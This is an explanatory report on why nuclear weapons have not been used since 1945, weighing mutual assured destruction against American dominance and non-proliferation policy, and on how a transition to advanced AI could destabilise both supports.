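# Why nuclear war has been avoided, and what that suggests about shifts of power during a transition to advanced AI

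## What is the argument, and what does a reader need to know to follow it?

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki on 6 and 9 August 1945. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since, although nine states now have them and several of those have fought wars, including some they lost. Scholars of international relations have two common explanations. One is mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each of two states can destroy the other even after being attacked. The other is the dominance of the United States, which has protected dozens of allies and written many of the rules that other states follow.

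Artificial intelligence has given this old question a new use. If AI changes which states are strong, or gives one of them a way to disarm another, then the conditions that kept the peace may not last. The argument in full goes like this:

1. No state has used nuclear weapons in war since August 1945.
2. Part of the reason is fear of retaliation. A state that attacked another nuclear power could expect its own destruction in return.
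3. Another part is American dominance, which gave allies less reason to build bombs of their own and gave rivals less hope of overturning the order by force.
4. Advanced AI could weaken both supports, by moving power quickly from one state to another or by threatening a state's ability to strike back.
5. The danger is greatest while the shift is under way, when the old supports are failing and states have not yet found new ones.

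No nuclear weapon has been used in war since 1945. That fact is undisputed, but the rest of the argument is open to doubt, because it is hard to show why a war did not happen when there is only one history to examine, and because the part about AI is a forecast.

Much of the writing on AI and nuclear war explains the avoidance of nuclear war by fear of retaliation alone. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives mutually assured destruction (MAD) as the reason nobody has an interest in starting a nuclear war, and leaves American power out of its explanation. Charles Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, comes closer to combining the two explanations. He describes the period since 1945 as an era of both American hegemony and nuclear weapons, in which the bomb gave rise to an American-led system of alliances, arms-control treaties,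 early-warning networks and export controls. He credits that system with keeping the number of nuclear states small and preventing direct wars between them. He thinks the system has been crumbling for some time as the West declines and China rises, and that AI makes the decline more dangerous.

Ferguson's claim about direct wars needs qualifying, because in May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, as the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) records in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Both governments then took steps to avoid escalation. Whether that counts as a war between nuclear powers depends on how much fighting one thinks a war requires. Ferguson also leaves nuclear weapons aside when he works out who gains from AI, so his case covers armies and drones but not the loss of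 a nuclear deterrent. The full argument is best read as combining scholarship on nuclear strategy and on great powers with a newer, more speculative literature on AI.

The two supports need not fail together, so "weaken both" is imprecise. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two kinds of lead that AI might produce. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could project power widely and subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed in place. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would have escaped deterrence altogether, and its rivals would be at its mercy. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) make much the same distinction for the United States. They argue that if deterrence survives, a United States that lost the AI race would lose the power to police the globe but could still defend its own territory.

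China could gain a subnuclear lead that ended American dominance without ending mutual assured destruction (MAD). Or the United States could gain a strategic monopoly, which would end MAD and make American dominance greater than ever. Anyone who thinks American dominance kept the peace might welcome the second outcome, if it came about without a war.

The fifth step is about getting there. According to *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, a state that sees a rival pulling ahead may decide that its best option is to fight before the gap grows too wide. AI might also help prevent wars, but the essay predicts that the added risk will come before anyone has tools strong and trusted enough to reduce it. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that such a period cannot last long and ends with one state in control, several states sharing power, or catastrophe.

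Another reason for worry doesn't depend on knowing what AI will do. Suppose, as the Effective Altruism Forum essay does for illustration, that the upheaval is as likely to cut the yearly risk of nuclear war to a tenth of its present level as to multiply it by ten. The risk seems fairly low today, so the cut would help only a little, while the increase could be ruinous. The average of the two outcomes is (10 + 0.1) / 2, or about five times the present risk. This result comes entirely from assuming that risk changes by multiples. If the risk were equally likely to rise or fall by the same absolute amount, the average would equal the present risk.

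### The terms

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to do something by threatening harm that would outweigh the gain. In nuclear deterrence, that harm is a nuclear strike in reply. Deterrence therefore depends on a state being able to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own, as Luisa Rodriguez explains in introducing an interview with Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on AI and deterrence. Extended deterrence, or the "nuclear umbrella", is a promise to defend allies too, with nuclear weapons if necessary.

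A first strike is an attack meant to disarm the opponent by destroying its missiles, bombers, submarines and command posts. Strategists call this kind of targeting counterforce. A second strike is the retaliation that the victim can still carry out afterwards. A state has a secure second strike if enough of its weapons would survive any first strike to inflict unacceptable damage. Mutual assured destruction (MAD) exists when both sides have a secure second strike. The number of warheads is a poor guide to whether a state has one, because a thousand missiles in known locations may contribute less to a second strike than a few dozen on a submarine that nobody can find.

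Unipolarity and hegemony are different, though people often use the words interchangeably. Unipolarity means that one great power is far stronger than the rest. Hegemony means that a state is strong enough to set and enforce the main rules among states, and does so. A country could be far stronger than all others but take no interest in running the world, which would be unipolarity without hegemony. During the Cold War, the United States led and largely ruled the Western camp, but the Soviet Union had comparable military strength, so this was hegemony over part of the world without unipolarity.

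A state launches a preventive attack because it fears the balance of power will worsen in the coming years. Hendrycks and his co-authors recall that in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme before China had a bomb. A state launches a pre-emptive attack because an enemy attack seems imminent, for instance after a warning that the other side is fuelling its missiles.

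The difference between pre-emption and prevention matters for MAD. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a paper on autonomous systems and nuclear stability, notes that the threat of mutual destruction led both superpowers to give pre-emption a smaller place in their war plans. Writers on AI do not always distinguish the two terms. Goldstein and Salib, for example, suggest that a country with advanced AI might attack "preemptively" before its rivals catch up, which would be a preventive attack as this report uses the term.

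Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Definitions of AGI differ in how demanding they are. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) require it to perform at least as well as the most competent humans, while Goldstein and Salib follow the charter of the company OpenAI, which refers to outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Rendall et al. note that a few writers think AGI has already arrived, and they treat superintelligence as a theoretical possibility for now. Many of the most alarming scenarios depend on superintelligence because they involve a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals.

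### Who has held nuclear power

The years since 1945 fall into five periods:

- 1945 to 1949, American monopoly. Only the United States has nuclear weapons, until the first Soviet test in August 1949.
- 1949 to the mid-1960s, American superiority. Both superpowers have the bomb, but the United States has far more warheads and better means of delivering them. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 belongs to these years.
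- The later 1960s to 1991, rough parity. The Soviet Union builds enough missiles, on land and at sea, that neither side can expect to escape destruction. The two governments sign their first agreement limiting strategic arms in 1972.
- From 1991, American unipolarity. The Soviet Union breaks up, and no other state comes near the United States in overall power. Russia keeps the Soviet arsenal, so nuclear parity outlasts the country that achieved it.
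- From roughly the 2010s, China's rise. China becomes a serious economic and military rival, and later begins to expand a nuclear force that it had kept small for decades.

The years 1949 and 1991 mark real events, but the other boundaries are conventions that historians could shift by several years without being wrong. Superiority also gave less security than the word suggests. In 1957 Henry Kissinger, later the American secretary of state, pointed out that the threat of all-out nuclear war lacked credibility because the risk was so great. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, retells this episode and argues that the present AI race resembles the nuclear race of those years.

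Neither explanation accounts for the whole period. Mutual destruction cannot explain the peace of 1945 to 1949, because the Soviet Union had no bomb to retaliate with. American dominance does not easily explain the peace of the 1970s, when Soviet nuclear forces matched the American ones. A defender of either explanation needs the other, or something else, to account for the remaining years.

The most widely used estimates of current nuclear arsenals come from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook. In the table, the stockpile is every warhead available for military use. Deployed warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The total is the stockpile plus retired warheads awaiting dismantling.

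| State | First test | Deployed | Stockpile | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 1945 | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 1949 | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| France | 1960 | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| China | 1964 | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| India | 1974 | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Israel | none confirmed | 0 | 90 | 90 |
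| All nine, January 2026 | | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

These are estimates, and they are getting harder to make. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement, and the two governments no longer exchange official data under it. The Federation of American Scientists publishes the same stockpile and total figures for 2026, but Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) compiled those too, so they don't independently confirm the estimates. The figures for deployed Chinese and Indian warheads are especially uncertain.

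Russia and the United States still hold about 83 per cent of the usable warheads. China's stockpile is about a sixth of the American one, though SIPRI judges that it is growing faster than any other country's. Even if China had 1,000 warheads by 2030, it would have only about a quarter as many as either Russia or the United States has today. But China already has more land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles than either country, and Kristensen and Korda think the new deployments strengthen its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

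### Three claims to keep apart

The argument contains three claims, and a person can accept one of them and reject the others.

One is that the two causes really did prevent nuclear war. Writers differ widely in how confident they are of this. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* says only that relative peace between nuclear states "arguably relied in part" on MAD, whereas TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* credits MAD, without qualification, with preventing catastrophic conflict for decades. Rendall and his co-authors think the absence of nuclear war has made governments complacent about a system that is statistically almost certain to fail in the long run. Even with a steady 1 per cent chance of nuclear war each year, the world would have about a 44 per cent chance of getting through 81 years without one, so we can't tell from the clean record alone whether the arrangement was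 safe or lucky.

Another claim is that AI could weaken those causes, a view Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) share in *Against racing to AGI*. Most plainly, if AI helped a state find all its opponent's nuclear weapons, the state could destroy them with much less fear of retaliation. Goldstein and Salib think this is possible but far from obvious, because submarines are hard to hear through seawater, even for a very capable AI. The political scientist Sarah Kreps discusses how faster progress towards AGI could instead make relations between nuclear powers more stable. Her paper appears in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection commissioned jointly with the research organisation RAND.

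The last claim is that the nuclear past is a sound guide to AI. This is separate from the earlier claims, since someone could believe that MAD worked and that AI threatens it, and still think the Cold War is a poor guide to what to do next. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) endorses the claim about as strongly as anyone does, calling nuclear policy a "satisfactory template" for AI arms control. Researchers have borrowed much more than deterrence theory. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a survey, covers models of the AI race built on nuclear arms races, as well as a "Chips for Peace" plan patterned on President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* takes a middle position. It argues that Cold War deterrence theory is the richest body of thought strategists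 have on mutual vulnerability, but that they should borrow from it selectively because of the differences between AI and nuclear weapons.

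## How is the threat of mutual destruction supposed to prevent nuclear war?

The theory predates the possibility of mutual destruction. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the design of the first atomic bombs, called them weapons for aggressors. Bernard Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, replied that this was true only if the attacker did not have to fear retaliation. Otherwise, he argued, the attacker might win the war and still suffer more physical destruction than any defeated country in history, and no victory would be worth that. Brodie wrote that the chief purpose of the American military, which had been to win wars, now had to be to avert them.

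Brodie didn't think the horror of the bomb would prevent war by itself. If a state could use atomic weapons without suffering the same in return, the bomb would encourage aggression, so the United States needed above all to guarantee that it could retaliate. Strategists have argued ever since over two of his other claims. He thought it would matter fairly little if one side had more bombs, and that retaliation need not be certain, because a good chance of it, or even the attacker's belief in one, would be enough to deter an attack.

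A nuclear state that is losing a war can still destroy the side that is winning. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of a 1966 book, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguishes brute force, which takes or holds something whatever the enemy wants, from the power to hurt, which works by making the enemy want to avoid pain. In most earlier wars, a state had to beat the enemy's army before it could do its worst to the enemy's people, because the army stood in the way. Nuclear weapons let a state do "monstrous violence to the enemy without first achieving victory", and do it within hours, before anyone has had time to reflect or bargain. Schelling thought this mattered more than the number of deaths. Japan was defenceless by August 1945, and he notes that the United States could probably have exterminated its population without nuclear weapons, given enough time and persistence. Japan,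 without nuclear weapons, could not have done the same to the United States.

### Retaliation has to survive the attack

*The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter 1958), a RAND paper that became a famous article the next year, argued that peace does not follow automatically once both sides have the bomb. Many Western writers believed by the late 1950s that it did, and Wohlstetter argued that their mistake was to count the weapons a state owned instead of those it would have left after an attack.

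Wohlstetter's best example came from the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that if the Soviet Union had ten thousand missiles with warheads and the United States had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, only a madman would attack. Wohlstetter pointed out that this assumes the ten bombs would reach their targets. Even if the Americans kept the bombers at ten separate places in extremely strong shelters, each bomber would have about a one in a million chance of surviving the attack aimed at it.

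Survival is also only one of the obstacles. Wohlstetter lists six, and a retaliatory force has to clear them all:

1. It must operate in peacetime at a bearable cost, without accidents or false alarms.
2. It must survive the enemy's attack.
3. Somebody must decide to retaliate and get the order through.
4. The weapons must have the range to reach enemy territory.
5. They must get past fighters and missile defences.
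6. They must destroy their targets despite shelters and evacuation.

The losses compound from one hurdle to the next. If each of the last five hurdles stopped one in ten of the weapons that reached it, only about 59 per cent of the force would do its job. If just one in ten survived the attack and the other odds stayed the same, the figure would fall to less than 7 per cent.

States have found several ways to get weapons past the second hurdle, but most of them make another hurdle harder to clear. A submarine can hide in the ocean, but an enemy can jam its communications or destroy the headquarters that would send the order to fire. A missile on a truck can keep moving, so an attacker needs to know its current location. But Wohlstetter thought nuclear convoys on European roads would alarm the governments concerned and raise the risk of accidents. Spreading bombers over more bases forces an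 enemy to mount a bigger raid, which is easier to detect. Dispersal is also expensive, because one missile costing about $16 million could destroy a squadron costing half a billion dollars over five years.

Bombers in the air are hard to hit. The public record showed that the average American bomber flew 31 hours a month, or about 4 per cent of the time, but many people believed that a third of the force was always flying, ready to fight.

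Missiles on submarines cost more than missiles in silos, but they are more likely to survive an attack. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, a 1966 budget paper, compared the ten-year cost of carrying a thousand pounds of payload on Minuteman missiles, which sat in underground silos, and on Polaris missiles, which were carried by submarines. Each thousand pounds in the inventory cost $4.5 million on Minuteman and $14.2 million on Polaris. Each thousand pounds that would survive a heavy Soviet attack and work reliably cost $62 million on Minuteman and $31.8 million on Polaris. The United States kept silos, submarines and bombers, so an attacker would have to solve three different problems at the same time.

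### How much destruction is enough?

McNamara called the American goal "assured destruction", the clear ability to destroy Soviet or Chinese society even after a surprise attack. Officials used the idea to decide how many weapons to buy. In one paper from the State Department records, an official judged 1,200 Minuteman missiles adequate because a larger force would add little military value.

The best-known standard was the ability to kill 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. The State Department's *Editorial Note* reports calculations that Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith had worked on in the Pentagon. If 100 one-megaton warheads reached the Soviet Union, they would kill about 37 million people, 15 per cent of the population, and destroy 59 per cent of industry. If 200 did, they would kill 21 per cent of the population and destroy 72 per cent of industry.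 Each warhead beyond that would add less and less damage.

So the standard sits roughly where the curve flattens. Enthoven and Smith called it a judgement by the secretary of defence that the president, Congress and apparently the public accepted. Nobody had found out what losses Soviet leaders would consider unbearable. An earlier planning paper at the National Security Archive gives a higher figure of 55 million people and more than two-thirds of industry.

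Wohlstetter would have doubted any fixed number. The Soviet Union lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered well. Its leaders might accept terrible losses if they thought holding back would be worse, for example because they were losing a war on their borders or expected an American attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* took from him the lesson that deterrent strength must be "overwhelming — not marginal". Brodie, by contrast, thought a good chance of retaliation would be enough.

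### Why exposure on both sides is calmer

A country can be safer when its enemy's weapons would survive a first strike, because it then has less reason to strike first. Suppose a government fears an imminent attack and would lose 1,000 if it waited and the attack came. If the enemy weapons that survived a first strike could inflict a loss of only 100, pre-emption looks worthwhile once the chance of an enemy attack passes 10 per cent. If the enemy has a secure second strike and the loss would still be 950, the chance has to pass 95 per cent.

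Suppose that only one side can disarm the other. The weaker side gains nothing by striking first, but it is afraid of losing its weapons. In a crisis it may move them about, prepare to fire on warning or let junior commanders launch. These steps look like preparation for an attack, and believing there is a 10 per cent chance of one is enough to give the stronger side reason to strike first. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, studied how such fears might multiply even between rational governments, as each worries about the other's worries. Secure weapons on both sides stop this from happening, because neither side has much reason to strike first and both know it.

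For the threat of mutual destruction to work, each side's people must be exposed to attack while its weapons are safe. Defending cities therefore became suspect. According to State Department records, McNamara argued that the United States should rely on its ability to inflict assured destruction instead of building the Nike-X missile defence. In 1972 the two superpowers signed a treaty that strictly limited such defences.

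The political scientists Robert Jervis and Kenneth Waltz worked out what this would mean for international politics, and their conclusions form the core of the nuclear revolution thesis. In *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), Jervis argued that if neither superpower can protect itself by winning, extra weapons add little influence, leaders should avoid crises, and the existing order becomes easier to defend. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), Waltz put more emphasis on how little judgement nuclear deterrence requires. Leaders have often started conventional wars because they misjudged who would win. But they can see without careful estimates that a few surviving warheads would cause a catastrophe, so a modest force is enough and doesn't need to match the enemy's.

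Waltz and Wohlstetter disagree about how certain retaliation must be to deter an attack. Waltz argues that an attacker must be nearly certain of destroying all the weapons the defender could retaliate with, since a plan with a 90 per cent chance of success has a 10 per cent chance of losing the attacker several cities. Wohlstetter wanted the defender to be nearly certain that its retaliation would get through. Waltz's view is more convincing when the attacker could simply leave things as they are, and Wohlstetter's when a government thinks it is facing disaster anyway.

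### How can a suicidal threat work?

An all-out attack is easier to deter than a limited one. If the Soviet Union had seized part of an American ally's territory, American retaliation against Soviet cities would have led to the destruction of American cities, so Moscow might not have believed the threat to retaliate.

Schelling's answer, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), is a "threat that leaves something to chance". If one person in a rowing boat tells a second person to row or he'll drown them both, the second person won't believe him. But if he starts rocking the boat so that it might tip over, the second person has a reason to row. A state can similarly take a step that makes nuclear war more likely without deciding to start one. The danger comes from things that neither government fully controls, such as a false alarm, a panicking officer or a misreading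 of the other side's intentions.

This changes the purpose of a limited war. American troops in Europe might have been too few to stop a Soviet invasion, but fighting them could have escalated into all-out war. Schelling compares this to a series of trip wires, each with a higher daily chance of setting off the larger war. Such a threat is also less disastrous if it fails. A government that threatens certain war and is ignored must either go to war or lose its credibility. If it has threatened only a one in twenty chance of war, it still has a 95% chance of avoiding it.

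Strategists call a contest in creating such risks brinkmanship. Suppose a state values some prize at 10, rates nuclear disaster at minus 1,000, and gets nothing if it backs down. If it stands firm, it wins the prize unless disaster comes first. Writing *p* for the chance of disaster and *v* for the value of the prize, standing firm is worthwhile when

(1 − *p*) × *v* − *p* × 1,000 > 0, which means *p* < *v* / (*v* + 1,000).

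The limit is about 1 per cent (10/1,010) for a state that values the prize at 10, and about 5 per cent (50/1,050) for a state that values it at 50. If the risk climbs slowly from zero, the first state gives up at about 1 per cent and the second gets the prize. So the more resolved side tends to prevail, even if it has fewer warheads.

| Value of the prize | Highest acceptable risk if disaster costs 1,000 | If disaster costs 500 |
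| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 4.8% | 9.1% |

In real crises, neither side knows the other's limit, and both have reason to exaggerate their own. These limits can also rise as a crisis continues. Suppose each week carries a 1 per cent risk of disaster, an expected loss of 10 units for each side. For the state that values the prize at 50, another week is worthwhile if it sees at least a one in five chance that the opponent will give in during that week. The same is true in the eleventh week, because the danger the state has already survived doesn't affect the calculation. But by then it has run a total risk of nearly 10 per cent, about twice what it would have accepted at the outset. Two governments that each expect the other to give in next week can therefore run a much larger risk than either would have agreed to in advance.

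*We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) models the Cuban missile crisis as this kind of contest, a game of chicken played over time in which both sides take risks. Treating resolve as a single number leaves out the psychology of leaders. Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott argue that leaders differ in their tolerance of risk, their self-control and their resilience, and that one leader can never be exactly sure what the other is thinking or feeling.

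The historian Marc Trachtenberg has a more basic doubt, discussed in RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II-5*. Schelling's theory requires a real possibility that war will start without anyone choosing it. Trachtenberg warns against talk of impersonal forces spiralling out of control, partly because it lets politicians avoid responsibility for their actions. If leaders do keep control, a war that nobody chooses is much less likely, and the suicidal threat is again harder to believe.

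### Peace at the top, fighting below

Brodie suggested early on, in a passage that Arms Control Wonk (2012) quotes, that the bomb could deter direct aggression against great powers without preventing the political crises that usually lead to war.

Glenn Snyder, another political scientist, gave the classic statement of the stability-instability paradox in 1965. The more certain two states are that neither will start a nuclear war, the safer each may feel in starting a smaller one. A government that expects its opponent to do almost anything to avoid nuclear war may conclude that it can seize a border post or arm rebels without much danger.

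Schelling argues, by contrast, that if small wars can grow into nuclear war by accident, fear of nuclear war deters some small wars too. He suggests this fear may have restrained the Chinese and the Russians over Quemoy, an island off the Chinese coast that Taiwan's government held. Even if they trusted everyone to be careful, they may have felt that nobody fully understood how small wars become large ones.

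The two effects can't both be at full strength in the same place. The nuclear balance gives leaders room to fight when they feel sure that a fight will stay limited. It restrains them when they aren't sure, but only because nuclear war could happen. MAD therefore can't both make nuclear war impossible and deter every lesser war through fear of it.

### Did the superpowers accept mutual vulnerability?

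The superpowers kept competing for nuclear advantage after they had built secure forces, although the nuclear revolution thesis implies that they should have relaxed. The United States made its missiles accurate enough to threaten Soviet silos, tracked Soviet submarines with microphones on the seabed, and planned attacks on Soviet command posts. The Soviet Union built heavy missiles that threatened American silos and dug deep bunkers for its leaders.

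Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), argue that nuclear-armed states have good reason to keep competing, because secure forces are hard to build and a rival's new technology can make them vulnerable. Brendan Rittenhouse Green, in *The Revolution That Failed* (2020), shows that American leaders in the later Cold War thought the nuclear balance could still shift and tried to shift it. They even used arms control to steer the competition towards areas where the United States was strong.

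McNamara, the official most closely associated with assured destruction, gives them some support. His 1966 memorandum also includes "damage limiting", the ability to reduce the harm an enemy could do, partly by destroying its weapons. He observed that the Soviets seemed to see American forces as a possible first-strike threat, just as the Americans saw Soviet forces, and were responding by putting missiles in hardened, dispersed silos. He also wanted to make it expensive for the Soviets to both protect their ability to retaliate and limit damage to themselves.

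Jervis answered this kind of evidence by arguing that mutual vulnerability is a fact, whatever policy a government adopts. The same memorandum supports him. McNamara estimated that even if the United States struck first, a war in 1971 would kill 28 per cent of Americans, and a war in 1976 would kill 24 per cent. Either would mean more than 50 million deaths, and both figures meet the standard he thought sufficient to deter Moscow. He rejected as "probably infeasible" an attempt to keep American deaths very low against any possible Soviet attack. These were forecasts, and he was using them to argue against costly programmes, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that Washington saw a way to escape mutual vulnerability.

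A government might still fund counterforce to gain bargaining power in a crisis, even if it never expected to survive a nuclear war in good shape. In the brinkmanship example, halving the damage a state would suffer in a disaster roughly doubles the risk it will accept, as the table above shows. The history casts serious doubt on the claim that secure second strikes put an end to military competition. It casts much less doubt on the narrower claim that neither side could attack and expect to escape ruin, and MAD's explanation of restraint depends on that narrower claim. Whether MAD actually prevented a war has to be judged from the record since 1945.

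### The balance in 2026

New START limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, as counted under the treaty's rules, and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also let each side inspect the other's forces. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, so the treaty was already weakened well before it expired.

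The treaty's end removes the limit on deployed warheads and much of the information each country had about the other's forces, but the two remain mutually vulnerable because both still have submarines at sea. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the United States has about 1,900 undeployed warheads in its military stockpile and Russia about 2,600, although some of these are for shorter-range weapons. Each country could load more warheads onto its existing missiles. Each now has to rely more on its own intelligence to find out whether the other is doing so, and planners who lack information tend to assume the worst.

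China was barely part of this balance when McNamara wrote. He did not expect China to have an intercontinental missile before the mid-1970s, and noted that its one missile submarine would need 40 to 45 days to reach American waters, which would give the US Navy time to sink it. China now has a small fleet of missile submarines and many mobile launchers. In 2021, researchers studying commercial satellite images found about 300 new missile silos under construction in the country's north and west.

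China may be building up its nuclear force so that enough of it would survive an American attack, as Wohlstetter recommended. Its silos, submarines and mobile launchers are consistent with that aim, as is its concern about American missile defences. Or China may want to deter outside intervention while it uses conventional force, above all against Taiwan, which would be an example of the stability-instability paradox. The same missiles could serve both purposes, so we can't tell which China intends by counting them.

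How the United States should respond to China's new silos depends on how many warheads are enough, which is an old dispute. By McNamara's standard, it needs enough warheads left after a first strike to devastate Russia and China, and the new silos hardly change that number. If it also wants to be able to destroy Chinese weapons before China launches them, every new silo is another target. It would then need more warheads to cover China and Russia together, and Russia, with no treaty limit in force, would have to decide whether to add more too.

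## How could American dominance have helped to prevent nuclear war?

The United States has long owned far more nuclear weapons than it needs to protect itself. In *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019), the historian Francis Gavin observes that the country has faced almost no threat of conquest since its civil war ended in 1865, yet has spent more on nuclear forces than any other state. He argues that Washington wanted those forces to protect distant allies and to keep those allies from building their own bombs. Both aims are part of the other common explanation of the nuclear peace, that a dominant United States kept order among other states.

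Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) offers a simple way to see how that could work. Gilpin assumed that a state tries to change the international order when it expects to gain more than it will lose. Write *p* for a challenger's chance of winning a war, *G* for what it would gain by remaking the order, and *C* for what the war would cost it whoever won. War is then worthwhile when

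*p* × *G* > *C*.

If *G* is 100 and *C* is 30, the challenger needs a better than 30 per cent chance of winning for war to be worthwhile. A dominant state can keep the peace by being so strong that the chance is only 10 per cent. It can also make the existing order so profitable for others that they would gain only 25 by overturning it, which is less than their losses from war even if they were certain to win. Mutual destruction instead raises *C*. If *C* is 1,000, war is not worthwhile whatever the challenger's chance of winning.

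Both explanations can be true of the same decision, which makes them hard to separate. A Soviet leader who thought a war would be both unwinnable and suicidal had two reasons to avoid it, and either would have been enough. American dominance may also have helped by limiting how many governments had nuclear weapons.

### A challenge nobody could win

In *The War Ledger* (1980), the political scientists A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler argued that equality between great powers is more dangerous than inequality, contrary to the older view that a rough balance keeps states cautious. On their "power transition theory", a major war becomes likely when a dissatisfied state catches up with the dominant one. If Organski and Kugler are right, a wide gap is safest, because the weaker side knows it would lose and the stronger side can get most of what it wants without fighting. Gilpin called the stronger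 side's ability to do this prestige, a reputation for power that lets a state settle disputes before anyone tests its strength.

Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, applied this reasoning to the years after the Soviet collapse. He thought American dominance would be peaceful and last for decades, because no other state could hope to win a war or a long rivalry against the United States. Most scholars at the time expected it to be brief and quarrelsome. Wohlforth also thought lesser powers would compete less with one another, because they would know that the side the United States backed would win. He thought the main threat to this arrangement was that the United States might lose interest in running it.

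Wohlforth's argument applies only when one state is far ahead of all the others, so it cannot explain the Cold War. It doesn't fit even the years of the American nuclear monopoly because, as Monteiro points out in *Unrest Assured*, the Soviet Union's unquestioned conventional superiority on the Eurasian landmass balanced American power in the late 1940s. Organski and Kugler would describe the Cold War differently, because they measured power mainly by national output, and the Soviet economy never came close to matching the American one. So whether the United States dominated the whole system during the Cold War depends on whether one measures power by army divisions in Europe or by the size of economies.

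Nuclear weapons complicate the argument further. Monteiro classes all eight other nuclear states as able to deter the United States. American superiority in ships, aircraft and money doesn't change that, but it might discourage the conventional wars and regional rivalries that could lead to nuclear war.

### Keeping the number of nuclear states low

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 nations had nuclear weapons. Four had them when he spoke, and nine have them now. The number of pairs of states that could fight a nuclear war grows much faster than the number of nuclear states. With *n* nuclear states there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 36 for nine states and 300 for 25. Most of those pairs would have no quarrel, but each new arsenal also adds a risk of accidents, theft and false alarms.

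Gavin (2015) argues in *Strategies of Inhibition* that the United States deserves much of the credit. Since the start of the nuclear age, it has tried to slow, halt and reverse the spread of nuclear weapons among friends as well as enemies. Alliances, treaties, sanctions, arms sales and threats of preventive attack all served this purpose, Gavin argues, although scholars usually study them separately.

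These policies weaken a government's reasons for building a bomb. If a country fears a stronger neighbour, an American guarantee of protection makes a bomb less necessary. A threat to withdraw the guarantee makes building one dangerous, because the country would be unprotected until the weapon was ready. Controls on the sale of nuclear technology lengthen that period. The policies also depend on American dominance. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) argue in *The End of Inhibition* that the United States has to be strong compared with other great powers as well as with the country it is pressing, because otherwise that country can find another protector.

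Protection alone may not be enough to stop an ally from seeking nuclear weapons, because a nervous ally has reason to want its own bomb in case the guarantee fails. West Germany pursued a nuclear option from 1954 to 1969, while American troops and nuclear weapons were on its soil. *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (Gerzhoy 2015) concludes from this history that a protector may also have to threaten to abandon its ally. According to a review of the article for ISSF, 12 of 27 American clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War despite American protection.

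South Korea began a nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States had decided to withdraw about 20,000 of its troops. The Americans pressed it not to buy a French plant for separating plutonium from spent reactor fuel, and made clear that the whole alliance was at stake. South Korea cancelled the purchase in 1976. Taiwan gave in to similar pressure in the 1970s, resumed work in secret, and had to shut down a research reactor in 1988 after a senior scientist defected to the United States. South Korea and Taiwan both depended on the United States for their survival. Israel and Pakistan were better able to resist American pressure, and both acquired nuclear weapons.

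Historians mostly accept that American pressure mattered, but they disagree about how much. Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017) collects several responses to Gavin. Hal Brands wonders how much the guarantees restrained West Germany and South Korea, and how much the American soldiers stationed there did. He also doubts that American opposition to Pakistan's nuclear programme was as steady as some scholars suggest, since President Carter's defence secretary admitted that Washington was setting its objections aside for the time being. Kennedy's figure is also a weak benchmark, because he was warning of what might happen if policy failed. Some of the countries he had in mind might have decided against the bomb anyway because of its cost or because their voters disliked it.

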